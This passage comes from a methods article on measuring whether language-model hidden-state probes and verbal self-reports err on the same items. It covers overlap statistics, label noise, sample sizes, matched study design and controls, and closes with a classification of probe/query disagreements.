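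A probe may repeat the model's false beliefs even though researchers train it on correct labels. If nothing in the hidden state distinguishes a misconception from a fact, labels on other items won't necessarily help the probe tell them apart. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for example, missed wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

A faulty answer key can produce the same pattern. If the key gives Sydney as Australia's capital and both readouts correctly accept Canberra, a researcher using the key will record a shared error. A researcher can test for this by checking the labels of items that both readouts seem to get wrong before attributing high containment to the model.

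A model can err because it lacks information rather than because it holds a false belief. Villuri and colleagues also gave a small model descriptions of an ant's movements on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On the longer paths, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output margin, where 0.5 is chance. When neither readout carries much information about the answer, there is little reason to expect their errors to coincide, unless both happen to lean towards the same answer.

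### Observations that separate the explanations

Containment alone can't identify the cause. It was 50% for nested margins and for the threshold offset, and roughly 80% for the degraded copy and for the shared false belief. A chance-corrected statistic would separate the first pair, but the second pair would still look similar.

Splitting the items into true and false ones is the easiest test, and it works best for detecting an offset. However, false beliefs can produce a similar split when the items are the model's own answers. A misconception leads the model to give a wrong answer that both the self-report and the probe classify as true, so most shared errors fall on false items. Researchers can distinguish an offset from false beliefs by looking at the false items that the probe gets right. A model that always answers Yes gets all of these wrong, whereas a model with a few false beliefs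 should get most of them right.

Asking repeatedly is more useful for identifying a degraded copy. Researchers can reword the question or sample several replies to the same wording, then take the majority verdict. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of reversing the probe's verdict, the majority of five attempts differs from the probe only about 3% of the time. The report's errors fall from 220 to about 121, while containment, the share of the probe's errors that the report repeats, rises from 85% to 97%. This test fails if certain items trigger the reversal every time.

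For questions with a numerical threshold, like the earlier one about a city's population, distance from the threshold helps distinguish the explanations. Under nested margins, both the self-report and the probe should become more accurate as the population moves away from a million, and the probe should become reliable sooner. Random reversals would still occur far from the threshold, for villages and megacities. Confident errors that both share far from the threshold would suggest a false belief or a bad label.

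The table gives the pattern for each cause acting alone, but causes can combine. For instance, if a report copied the probe imperfectly and also leaned towards Yes, containment would be high in both classes but higher among false items.

| Explanation | Containment in the example (chance level) | True and false items separately | Asking repeatedly | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
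| Nested margins | 50% (15%) | Above chance in both classes | Replies vary near the boundary and are steady elsewhere | Both error rates fall, the probe's sooner |
| Degraded copy | 85% (22%) | 85% in both classes | The majority moves towards the probe's verdict, right or wrong | Reversals occur at every distance |
| Threshold offset, always Yes | 50% (50%) | 0% for true items, 100% for false ones | The model keeps saying Yes | The report is wrong on false items at every distance |
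| Separate pathways | 22% (22%) | Equal to the report's error rate in each class | The majority has no special tendency to repeat the probe's errors | No single distance need predict both sets of errors |
| Shared false belief | 78% (13%) | Mostly on false items if the model is judging its own answers | Both readouts repeat the same errors | Shared errors can lie far from the boundary |

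## How is the overlap measured, and how many items does it take?

Suppose researchers test the probe and the self-report on the same 1,000 items. The probe is wrong on 100 items and the self-report on 250, including 70 where both are wrong. That leaves 30 items where only the probe is wrong, 180 where only the self-report is wrong, and 720 where both are right.

| | Report right | Report wrong |
|---|---|---|
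| **Probe right** | 720 | 180 |
| **Probe wrong** | 30 | 70 |

Containment is 70%. Chance alone would give 25%, or 25 shared errors and 75 exceptions. The observed overlap is much larger than chance, but the 30 exceptions rule out strict nesting, provided the answer key is right. A useful statistic should therefore show where the result falls between chance overlap and full nesting.

### Loevinger's H

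Questionnaire designers have a similar problem. In a perfect Guttman scale, the questions run from mild to strong, and anyone who endorses a strong one also endorses every milder one. *Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* applies this to possessions, where owning any asset on the list should imply the ability to own everything lower on it. Owning a rare asset but not a more common one counts as a Guttman error. Some inconsistency always arises in practice, as Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos (2026) note in *Guttman error graphs*, so researchers measure how far the data depart from a perfect scale.

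Here a probe error plays the part of the rare asset and a report error the part of the common one. An exception is then a Guttman error. Loevinger's H compares the number of exceptions with the number expected by chance:

H = 1 − observed exceptions / expected exceptions = 1 − 30/75 = 0.60

H is 1 if there are no exceptions, 0 if there are as many as expected by chance, and negative if there are more. It can also be computed from containment, as (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25).

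H suits this question because the 180 items that only the report gets wrong don't count against nesting. *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) gives an example from ecology, where a biologist may want a coefficient that equals 1 when one species lives only where another does, even if the other also lives elsewhere. H has this property, unlike many better-known coefficients.

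H can mislead because it measures how nearly the smaller set of errors lies inside the larger one, whichever readout made them. If the probe made 250 errors and the report 100, with 70 shared, H would still be 0.60, but it would describe how nearly the report's errors lie inside the probe's. Only 28% of the probe's errors would also be report errors. Containment always measures that share, so it should appear next to H.

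The political scientist Rob Mokken proposed cut-offs for H that questionnaire researchers still use: below 0.3 is poor, 0.3 to 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.5 is moderate, and above 0.5 is strong. An H of 0.60 therefore counts as strong, which is misleading here because the self-report would still be right on 30 of the 100 items the probe gets wrong.

A high H doesn't identify the cause of the overlap either. In the earlier examples comparing explanations, nested margins gave an H of 0.41, and a shared false belief gave 0.74.

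### Error consistency

Research on machine vision uses a different measure. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) tested whether neural networks and people misclassify the same pictures. They recorded whether each network and person classified each picture correctly, then compared these right/wrong outcomes using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. This agreement, which they call error consistency, was high between networks, but close to zero between networks and people in two of their three experiments with altered pictures.

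In the running example, the readouts are both right on 720 items and both wrong on 70, so their outcomes match on 79% of items. Chance alone would make them match on

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

of items. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the readouts cover:

κ = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

Kappa could not have been much higher than this, so its low value doesn't show that the overlap is weak. If all 100 probe errors were also report errors, the outcomes would match on 850 items and kappa would be only 0.50, because the other 150 report errors would still count as disagreement. Kappa measures whether two judges fail on the same items, so it stays below 1 when one judge's errors are only a subset of the other's.

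Error consistency (kappa) can never be high when two accuracies differ substantially, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Geirhos and colleagues therefore overstate its independence when they describe it as "disentangled from accuracy". Probes and self-reports usually do differ substantially in accuracy, so a low published kappa between a good probe and a poor self-report is compatible with the self-report being wrong on every item the probe gets wrong.

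Dividing the observed kappa by its maximum gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, the same as H. Warrens showed that kappa and a family of related coefficients all equal H when rescaled to be 0 under independence and 1 at the highest value the error rates allow.

Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa using a simple model in which the report copies the probe's outcome, right or wrong, on a random share of items and makes errors at its own rate on the rest. If both readouts have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. When the accuracies differ, as in the running example, kappa needs a correction. The example corresponds to a report that copies half of the probe's outcomes and is wrong on 40% of the other items. Of the probe's 100 errors, it would repeat 50 by copying and another 20 through its own errors.

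The picture is useful for simulating a study in advance, but it isn't evidence that any copying happens. The same table also fits a probe that copies 24% of the report's outcomes.

There are many more such coefficients. In *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021) simulated pairs of yes/no variables and found that how common the "yes" values were often affected which coefficients behaved alike. A reader can't convert one coefficient into another without knowing the error rates. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts so that readers can compute any coefficient they prefer.

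### McNemar's test compares error rates

McNemar's test is a common choice for comparing two classifiers on the same items, and it uses exactly the cells that seem relevant here: the 30 items that only the probe gets wrong and the 180 that only the report gets wrong. The statistic is

(180 − 30)² / (180 + 30) ≈ 107

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this is very strong evidence that the probe and the report have different error rates. McNemar's test checks whether the two cells could be equal in the long run, which would mean that the probe and the report were equally accurate.

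Keeping the error totals at 100 and 250 and changing only the overlap makes this plain.

| Shared errors | Exceptions | Report errors only | H | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| 70 | 30 | 180 | 0.60 | 107 |
| 25 | 75 | 225 | 0 | 75 |
| 0 | 100 | 250 | −0.33 | 64 |

McNemar's test is highly significant in every row, including the one where the readouts never fail on the same item. Two readouts with 100 errors each would score 0 whether they shared 99 of those errors or none. A significant result therefore shows only that the probe is more accurate than the report.

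Researchers can use Mokken's test for H to check whether the overlap exceeds chance. *A two-step, test-guided Mokken scale analysis, for nonclustered and clustered data* gives the formula, which multiplies the correlation between the two sets of outcomes by the square root of one less than the number of items. Here the correlation is about 0.35 and the result is about 11, far above the one-sided critical value of 1.645, so unrelated errors are a very poor explanation of the table. The test doesn't address strict nesting, the opposite extreme from unrelated errors.

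### The probe's errors set the sample size

Containment is a proportion of the probe's errors, so its precision depends mainly on how many errors the probe makes. If 70 of the probe's 100 errors are shared, the 95% confidence interval for containment runs from roughly 60% to 79%. Adding 9,000 easy items that both readouts get right would barely narrow this interval, but it would lower the chance level from 25% to 2.5% and so change H and kappa.

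Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to get an interval for H or kappa. A program draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the statistic, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the running example, the interval for H would be very roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

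The draw must keep each item's two outcomes together. If the dataset contains several answers to each question, the program should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together and so aren't independent evidence.

These intervals can be wide enough to change conclusions. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of 52 vision models, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, although they still found that people agree with each other more than with the models. They suggest using at least 1,000 trials per classifier and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, with an upper limit of 90%, which the probe in the running example has already reached.

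Bootstrapping fails when a study finds no exceptions, which is the case that matters most for strict nesting. Resampling the data can't produce an exception, so every repetition gives a containment of 100% and the confidence interval has no width. The next probe error could still be an exception.

Medical researchers have a formula for this situation, because small trials of a new treatment often end without a single case of the side effect they were looking for. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest true rate that remains compatible with seeing no events in *n* patients. At 95% confidence, it is

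1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of probe errors, and an event is an exception, meaning a probe error that the report does not repeat. If the probe makes ten errors and the report repeats all ten, the true exception rate could still be about 26%. If the true rate were 25%, a study with ten probe errors would find no exceptions about 6% of the time.

| Probe errors, none of them exceptions | Highest plausible exception rate | Items needed, 90% accurate probe | Items needed, 98% accurate probe |
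|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100 | 500 |
| 59 | just under 5% | 590 | 2,950 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 2,990 | 14,950 |

The items used to measure overlap must all be held out from the probe's training. If a study trains its probe on 60% of its 500 questions, 200 are left for testing, and a 90% accurate probe would get only about 20 of those wrong. Training several probes, each with a different part of the data held out, lets every question serve as a test item once. Analyzing true and false items separately requires enough probe errors in each class, which can double the number of items needed or increase it further.

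Ten shared errors out of ten can still be strong evidence that the two sets of errors are related. If the report were wrong on 25% of items and its errors were unrelated to the probe's, the chance of that result would be about one in a million. Ruling out independence can therefore take far fewer items than coming close to establishing strict nesting. The evidence is weaker if the report errs more often. If it were wrong on 80% of items, the same result would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

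Using harder questions produces more probe errors, but containment on those questions may differ from containment on ordinary ones. Shifting the probe's cut-off also produces more errors but, as shown earlier, can change containment by itself.

### Wrong labels create shared errors

So far, we have assumed that every label in the answer key is correct. Suppose the probe makes 50 real errors on 1,000 items, the report makes 200, and the two are independent, so they share 10. Containment is then 20%, exactly the chance level. Now suppose that 2% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong.

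As in the earlier Canberra example, a wrong label turns an item that both readouts got right into a shared error. It also turns an item that only the report got wrong into an exception. Both readouts are right on most items, so most wrong labels create shared errors.

| | True count | Recorded count with 2% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 10 | 25 |
| Exceptions | 40 | 43 |
| Report errors only | 190 | 187 |
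| Both right | 760 | 745 |
| Containment | 20% | 37% |

Containment nearly doubles, and correcting for chance doesn't help much. The self-report's recorded error rate rises only from 20% to 21%, so H rises from 0 to about 0.20 even though the errors are independent.

Wrong labels can also hide real nesting. If the report repeated all 50 of the probe's errors, the same 2% rate of wrong labels would still produce about three false exceptions among the 150 items that only the report gets wrong. A single exception is therefore not enough to reject strict nesting.

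Wrong labels do more damage when the probe is more accurate. A probe with only 10 real errors would have about 30 recorded ones, two thirds of them due to wrong labels. High containment between an excellent probe and a mediocre report is therefore suspect until someone has checked the answer key.

This doesn't require checking all 1,000 labels. In the example with 50 real errors, the probe has 68 recorded errors, and checking those by hand would remove the 19 false ones and bring containment back to 20%. The checker should go through every recorded probe error without seeing the report's verdict. Checking only the exceptions, as someone who expects nesting might, would remove the false exceptions but leave the false shared errors, raising containment to 39%.

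Real mistakes in an answer key are unlikely to be random. They are probably more common on ambiguous or outdated questions, where the readouts may also be less reliable, and that would make the size of the distortion harder to predict.

### From single errors to error probabilities

Even with perfect labels, one verdict per item is a poor test of nested zones, because an unreliable readout can be right by luck. Estimating how often each readout fails on each item is a more direct test.

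For the verbal self-report, researchers can sample many replies or reword the question. If the reply is a single Yes or No, they don't need to sample for a given wording, because they can use the model's probability for each reply directly. The model that gave Yes a probability of 0.78 for the wrong year of the Tay Bridge collapse would endorse that year 78% of the time if its replies were drawn from those probabilities.

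Researchers can train many versions of the probe and count how many misclassify the item. Logistic regression normally gives the same probe each time it runs on the same data, so each version needs a different random selection of training items. Every selection must exclude the item being tested.

With 20 probes and 20 replies per item, four invented items might look like this:

| Item | Probe wrong | Report wrong | Bearing on nested zones |
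|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | Fits: both are unreliable |
| B | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Fits: only the report is unreliable |
| C | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Counts against |
| D | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Fits, but margins don't explain near-certain errors |

A study with one probe and one reply would record item A as an exception about a third of the time (0.55 × 0.60), although A is what we would expect if the zones are nested. It would also record C as an exception most of the time, so only the repeated verdicts can distinguish A from C.

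The probabilities also give a steadier estimate of containment. If *p* is the probe's error probability on an item and *r* is the report's, containment averaged over every pairing of a probe with a reply is

sum of (*p* × *r*) / sum of *p*

For the four items in the table, this is 1.17/2.40, or about 49%. Items on which the probe fails more often get more weight, and B gets none because the probe never fails on it.

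By Carter and Woolson's formula, 20 replies without an error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 14%, so item C alone doesn't show that the report is wrong there less than 5% of the time. Showing that would take 59 correct replies in a row. Pooling items like C is easier, but 30 such items with 20 replies each count as 30 cases, not 600, because replies about the same item are not independent evidence about other items.

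Selection can also bias the result. The 30 exceptions in the running example qualified partly because the report happened to be right on the first attempt, so including that attempt makes the report look more reliable than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using one batch of probes and replies to choose the items and a fresh batch to estimate the error rates.

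## How should a study match the two readouts?

Suppose a probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question, while the self-report comes after the model has written its answer. If the two fail on different items, the reason may be that the model was judging an existing answer in its self-report, while the probe's prediction came before the answer was written. No statistic can correct for this afterwards, so researchers need to design the study so that both readouts have the same task.

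### The same target

Both readouts should judge the same property of the same answer. A model that samples its answers may get a question right once and wrong the next time, so both verdicts must concern one particular answer. Questions about ability don't meet this requirement. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models, "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" A model that says Yes is predicting that it can answer, not judging a particular answer as it would if asked "Is 1878 correct?"

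The labels must also match how the model interprets the self-report question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin first limited a small model to 224 tokens per answer on grade-school maths problems, and 60.6% of its answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's software could read were correct. Many of the original "incorrect" labels therefore meant that the model had run out of tokens. A probe can learn to predict this from labelled examples, but a model with no information about the limit has no basis for including it in its self-report.

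Automatic grading can also distort the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 grades by hand and disagreed with five. In all five, the software had marked a correct maths answer wrong because of its formatting. Like the faulty key in the Canberra example, such grades can make both readouts appear wrong on the same item when neither is.

### The same moment

A probe can read the model before the answer, just after it, or after the question about it, and the information available differs at each point. Kumaran and colleagues added a vector to Gemma 3 27B's hidden state at one position at a time. Adding it at the last position before the answer didn't change the model's stated confidence, but adding it at the first position after the answer did, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. A probe that reads before that point probably misses much of the evaluation that the report draws on.

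Reading too late causes the opposite problem. At the last position of the confidence prompt, the model turns its final hidden state directly into its reply. A probe there can share the report's errors simply because it detects what the model is about to say.

The main comparison is therefore fairest just after the answer, before the model sees any question about it. Lu reads the answer's last token, while Kumaran and colleagues prefer the next position because the last token is part of the answer's content. Either position is reasonable if researchers choose it before they see the results.

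Reading the probe before the model answers is difficult because the model may state its conclusion before the line where it gives its final answer. Kirin's early tests stopped at that line, but in one set of 1,557 answers to logic questions, 56% contained the correct conclusion before it. The probe could therefore succeed by checking an answer instead of predicting one.

Moran and Whiting found that models that reason in writing often solved a maths problem while answering a question about their confidence. Their reports then benefit from a second attempt that was not in the probe's input. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this by telling the model to output only its confidence. A study could do the same for its main comparison and test reports with reasoning separately.

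In a conversation, a study should take both readouts from the same turn, because one extra turn can move them in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* followed 200 trivia questions across two turns, with four kinds of second turn. Stated confidence fell on average in all four, while the probe's score rose in three. When the second turn was the kind labelled "correct", accuracy rose to 84.5% and the probe's score rose by 0.17, but stated confidence fell by 0.15. Comparing a probe from one turn with a report from the other would mix these changes with real differences between the readouts.

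### Comparable use of labels

A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of graded answers, whereas the model usually gets none before it judges its own. The probe can therefore learn grading rules that the model has no access to, such as a rule that rejects surnames without first names. Errors that appear only in the verbal reports might then be due to missing instructions.

One way to match the two readouts is to put graded examples in the model's prompt and train a probe on exactly the same examples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) matched the number of examples in this way when they re-examined an experiment in which a model predicts labels computed from its own hidden states. For a second experiment, they trained classifiers on up to 450 examples but compared them with published results for models that had seen 30, so the classifiers' success is weaker evidence.

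Few probes work well when trained on only the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, so a study can also keep the fully trained probe and use its training labels to adjust the verbal report's scale and cut-off. The adjusted report won't reflect everything the probe has learned, but the adjustment distinguishes errors caused by a poor scale from those caused by missing information.

### Cut-offs from separate data

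A study must set the cut-offs for both readouts by the same rule, using data separate from the test items. Ghosh and colleagues reserved 20% of each set of questions for calibration, which would suit this purpose.

Counting scores above 0.5 as "correct" can treat the two readouts very differently, even when the same cut-off applies to both. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task where Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their measures, calibrated verbal confidence never exceeded 0.5. The cut-off would therefore turn every verbal report in those nine combinations into "incorrect".

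A better rule is to match how often each readout accepts an answer. If 60% of the calibration answers are correct, researchers can set separate thresholds for the probe and the report so that 60% of all calibration answers score above each one. This removes most of the threshold offset, but it changes what the report means. An answer with a Yes probability of 0.78 might now count as rejected even though the model would usually say Yes. Researchers should also analyze the model's plain Yes or No separately, since that is what a user sees.

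Lu leaves out uncertain verdicts, which suits a study of clear self-judgements. A test of nested margins should keep them, because they are the items near the report's boundary, where the theory predicts many of the exceptions.

### Several wordings, and whole groups held out

Different forms of self-report barely agreed in the models Ghosh and colleagues tested, so a result from one wording may not hold for another. Researchers should fix several wordings in advance and publish the overlap for each, rather than report only the one that gives the neatest nesting. At least one should reverse the question, for example "Is the answer above wrong?" A model that says Yes to everything accepts its answer under the usual wording and rejects it under the reversed one. Lu used a similar check, replacing Yes and No with the letters X and Y, swapping their meanings, and averaging the two results.

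When researchers split the data, related items must stay in the same set. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so close relatives of the test items ended up in the training set and inflated the results. In a study of overlap, such leakage removes the probe's errors on test items with relatives in the training set, and the errors that remain are unrepresentative. A group of related items may need to include more than one question, because "When did the Tay Bridge collapse?" and "Which Scottish bridge collapsed in 1879?" test the same fact.

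How the data are divided into folds can affect the result even without leakage. In one of Kirin's tests, the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline. When Kirin repeated the division 31 times, the confidence interval for this improvement excluded zero in only 16 of them. Researchers should therefore publish their folds as well as their code.

### A classifier that sees only the text

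Matching the readouts doesn't show why their errors overlap. Both might respond to something as simple as the question's topic. A classifier that predicts the same labels from the text alone can test this.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, most of the probes that failed this test were on factual recall, where 9 of 11 did no better than word counts. All four probes on grade-school arithmetic did better than word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an equally discouraging result for predicting correctness. Adding hidden states to the best prediction from prompt features raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between folds.

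Probes sometimes outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify what capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes identified the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two of the stronger text classifiers. But this is a property of the request, so the result provides little evidence about whether probes detect correct answers.

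A probe looks better than it is when the study compares it only with a weak text classifier. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 from 48 tokens of reasoning. A word-count classifier with the same text reached only 0.641, but DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained for the task, reached 0.770. A study needs to compare its probe with at least one strong text classifier.

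The verbal self-report needs this control as well. In an introspection experiment, Singh and colleagues had models predict labels that came from the models' own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models when both had the same number of examples. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text instead, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

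Besides comparing accuracy, researchers should calculate containment for the text classifier as well as the probe. If the self-report repeats 70% of the probe's errors and 68% of the text classifier's, the overlap gives almost no evidence that the self-report and the probe share an internal signal.

### The output margin

A study can save the output margin between Yes and No to show how close the model came to the other reply. The margin also helps separate a misplaced cut-off from missing information. If the model endorses all its answers but gives wrong ones a smaller margin, a better cut-off will fix many report errors. Changing the cut-off won't fix these errors if right and wrong answers have the same margins.

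*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) takes the probabilities of Yes and No from the same prompt that the probe reads, so the wording and the moment are the same for both readouts. It also compares the probe with two other output signals, the uncertainty of each generated token and the agreement among three sampled answers.

Matching the two readouts is useful because a probe applied to a yes/no prompt may do little more than predict the model's upcoming answer. If the probe's scores track the output margin and it errs on the same items as the verbal report, it is probably picking up the report itself.

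### A probe on another model's hidden states

A text classifier may miss some of what makes a question hard, so a probe on a second language model is a stricter control. Researchers show both models the same question, then train one probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. If both probes do equally well, the first model's hidden states give no advantage over the second's.

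*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on other models' hidden states. It used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then added one with 32 billion. The questions came from three factual datasets and two maths datasets, and the probes used hidden states from the end of the question, before any answer. On the full test sets, a model's own probes did about as well as the best probe on another model. Only Gemma-2-9B's own probes had a consistent advantage on factual questions, of about 0.02 in AUROC.

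The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. When two models usually succeed on the same questions, signs that one will succeed also predict the other's success. The researchers therefore left the probes unchanged and tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

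The table gives the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Model whose answers the probes predict | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
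| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All eight differences on factual questions where models disagree were statistically significant. On the third factual set, Mintaka, only Llama's difference was significant when the comparison included the larger model. There was no such advantage on maths questions. The advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from how each model retrieves facts from memory.

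These advantages are small, and the probes behind them perform poorly on the disputed questions. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the room left for improvement, so the underlying scores can be calculated. For the three smaller models, the models' own probes score only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disputed factual questions, close to chance.

The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On disputed questions, the first model fails whenever the second succeeds, so any sign in the second model's hidden states that it will succeed is misleading about the first. Part of the gap between the probes may come from this misleading signal rather than from better information in the first model. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but it is weaker evidence that a model's own probe is especially informative.

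### Difficulty that every model shares

Agreement between models also shows how much overlap can arise without a shared mechanism. Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and on 80 questions they are either both right or both wrong. Then they are both wrong on 30. The second model therefore fails on 75% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 40% by chance, even though they exchange no information while answering. Obscure facts are hard for both, and both learned from similar text.

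The same can happen with a probe and a report that use separate signals, as in the earlier example with 200 hard items.

Moran and Whiting provide evidence that different models' self-reports reflect a similar ranking of questions by difficulty. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia facts, a single factor explained about 55% of the variation in the yes/no replies. The replies largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily each model answered yes.

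They also compared a model's own judgement, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average judgement of all the models. The group average predicted the model's success better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model's own. Part of this advantage comes from averaging across models, which cancels out individual quirks that remain when one model's 20 attempts are averaged. Still, if a model's reports contained much private knowledge, they should have predicted its success better than the group average more often.

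The shared sense of difficulty was only partly accurate. Across all SQuAD questions, it correlated at 0.591 with the questions' actual difficulty for the models. The correlation fell to 0.230 on contentious questions, where between 10% and 90% of models succeeded and between 10% and 90% expected to. Removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation, so the fall overstates the change. The study has no probes, so it supports only half of the explanation, that reports track shared difficulty.

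Researchers can test whether shared difficulty explains the overlap in errors by asking a second model to judge the first model's answers. If the second model repeats the probe's errors as often as the first model's self-report does, shared difficulty is a sufficient explanation.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty constant. In Kirin's second set of logic questions, the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. However, a word-count classifier did so in 75%, so this design still needs the text control.

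### Which items to include

To estimate how common exceptions are, researchers need a random sample from a defined set of questions, including the easy ones. The estimate applies only to that set, so a figure from a trivia benchmark doesn't show how often exceptions occur in ordinary use.

The report is wrong on every conflict item by definition, so any probe error in such a sample is a shared error, and containment is 100% whatever the model is like. Conflict items therefore can't be used to estimate containment, but they can show how many of the report's errors the probe avoids. Lu states that such a sample doesn't estimate how common conflicts are in ordinary output. Lu also kept only questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and took one answer of each kind, so half the answers were correct however accurate the model was.

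Sampling only items on which the probe and the report disagree causes the opposite problem. The two are then never wrong on the same item, so containment is always zero.

A graded sample is best for testing nested margins. For a city of 1.3 million people, researchers could ask the model whether it has more than 0.5, 1, 1.2, 1.4 or 2 million inhabitants, then collect both readouts' verdicts on each answer. Varying the threshold for the same city separates the effect of closeness to the threshold from that of the city's obscurity. All questions about one city must stay in the same fold. Researchers must also choose the thresholds carefully, since almost any city has fewer than 20 million people and a text classifier could exploit that. They must calculate the distance to the threshold from population figures. If they used the probe's score instead, its least confident verdicts would count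 as near the boundary by definition.

A graded sample usually contains too many close cases to show how common exceptions are, but weighting can correct this. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are close to the boundary, and a study tests 500 close items and 500 distant ones. If 50 of the close items and 5 of the distant ones are exceptions, the rate in the sample is 5.5%. Applying each group's rate to the full set gives 10% of 1,000 plus 1% of 9,000, or 190 expected exceptions, which is a rate of 1.9%.

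| Sampling plan | Can it estimate how common exceptions are? | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| All items, or a random sample of them | Yes, for the set they come from | Measuring containment |
| Conflict items only | No, exceptions can't occur | Seeing which report errors the probe avoids |
| Items graded by distance | Only with known weights | Testing whether the unreliable zones are nested |

### A protocol for a decisive study

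1. **Choose two sets of questions.** Use a random sample to measure containment and a graded set with numerical thresholds to test the zones. If the probe is about 90% accurate on correct and incorrect answers alike, 3,000 answers of each kind would give about 300 probe errors in each class.
2. **Fix the rules in advance.** Write down the target, the position and layer the probe reads, the wordings, the folds and the rule for cut-offs before looking at any test result.
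3. **Record one answer per question.** Save the hidden state just after it, then ask about the answer in at least five wordings, without letting the model reason first.
4. **Train the probes on other groups.** Each item needs verdicts from several probes that never saw its group.
5. **Give the report some labels too.** Collect one set of reports with no examples and another with graded examples in the prompt, and train an extra probe on those same examples.
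6. **Run the controls on the same items.** These are a strong text classifier, the output margin, a probe on a second model's hidden states, and the second model's own judgement of each answer. Calculate how often the report repeats the errors of each control classifier or probe, and how often the second model's judgement repeats the main probe's errors.
7. **Check the labels.** Review the recorded probe errors blind, as described earlier.

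The most important thing to publish is a table with one row per item, so that anyone can recount the exceptions under a different rule. Each row should give the question, the answer, the original and corrected labels, the item's group and fold, and its distance from the boundary if it has one. It should also give every score and verdict from each probe, each wording of the self-report and each control, along with the cut-offs.

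Strict nesting would gain strong support if the self-report repeated all of roughly 300 checked probe errors in each class, and repeated more of them than the second model's judgement did. Exceptions that recurred on a group of similar items, with new probes and reports, would count against nesting.

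## Do probes and the model's answer probabilities err on the same items?

Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, compare probes with a model's answers to questions about the world, such as "Does this conclusion follow from the premises?" Neither study includes questions about the model itself, such as whether it knows the answer, so the results bear on self-reports only indirectly. However, one of the studies gives enough figures to reconstruct the four-cell table for one model.

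This section compares the probe with the model's answer instead of its self-report, so an exception is an item the probe gets wrong and the answer gets right.

### Where GPT-2 and GPT-J disagreed with their probes

Liu and colleagues examined which items probes and queries disagree on, as well as how often each is right. They query a model by taking whichever answer it gives the higher output probability. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models with about 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on three datasets: BoolQ (yes/no questions that people really asked), SciQ (school science questions), and CREAK (true and false claims about well-known people and things).

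For each item, they compared the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer with the probability that the query gave it. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- **Deception:** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.
- **Confabulation:** one readout is confident and the other is uncertain.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some items and the query on others.

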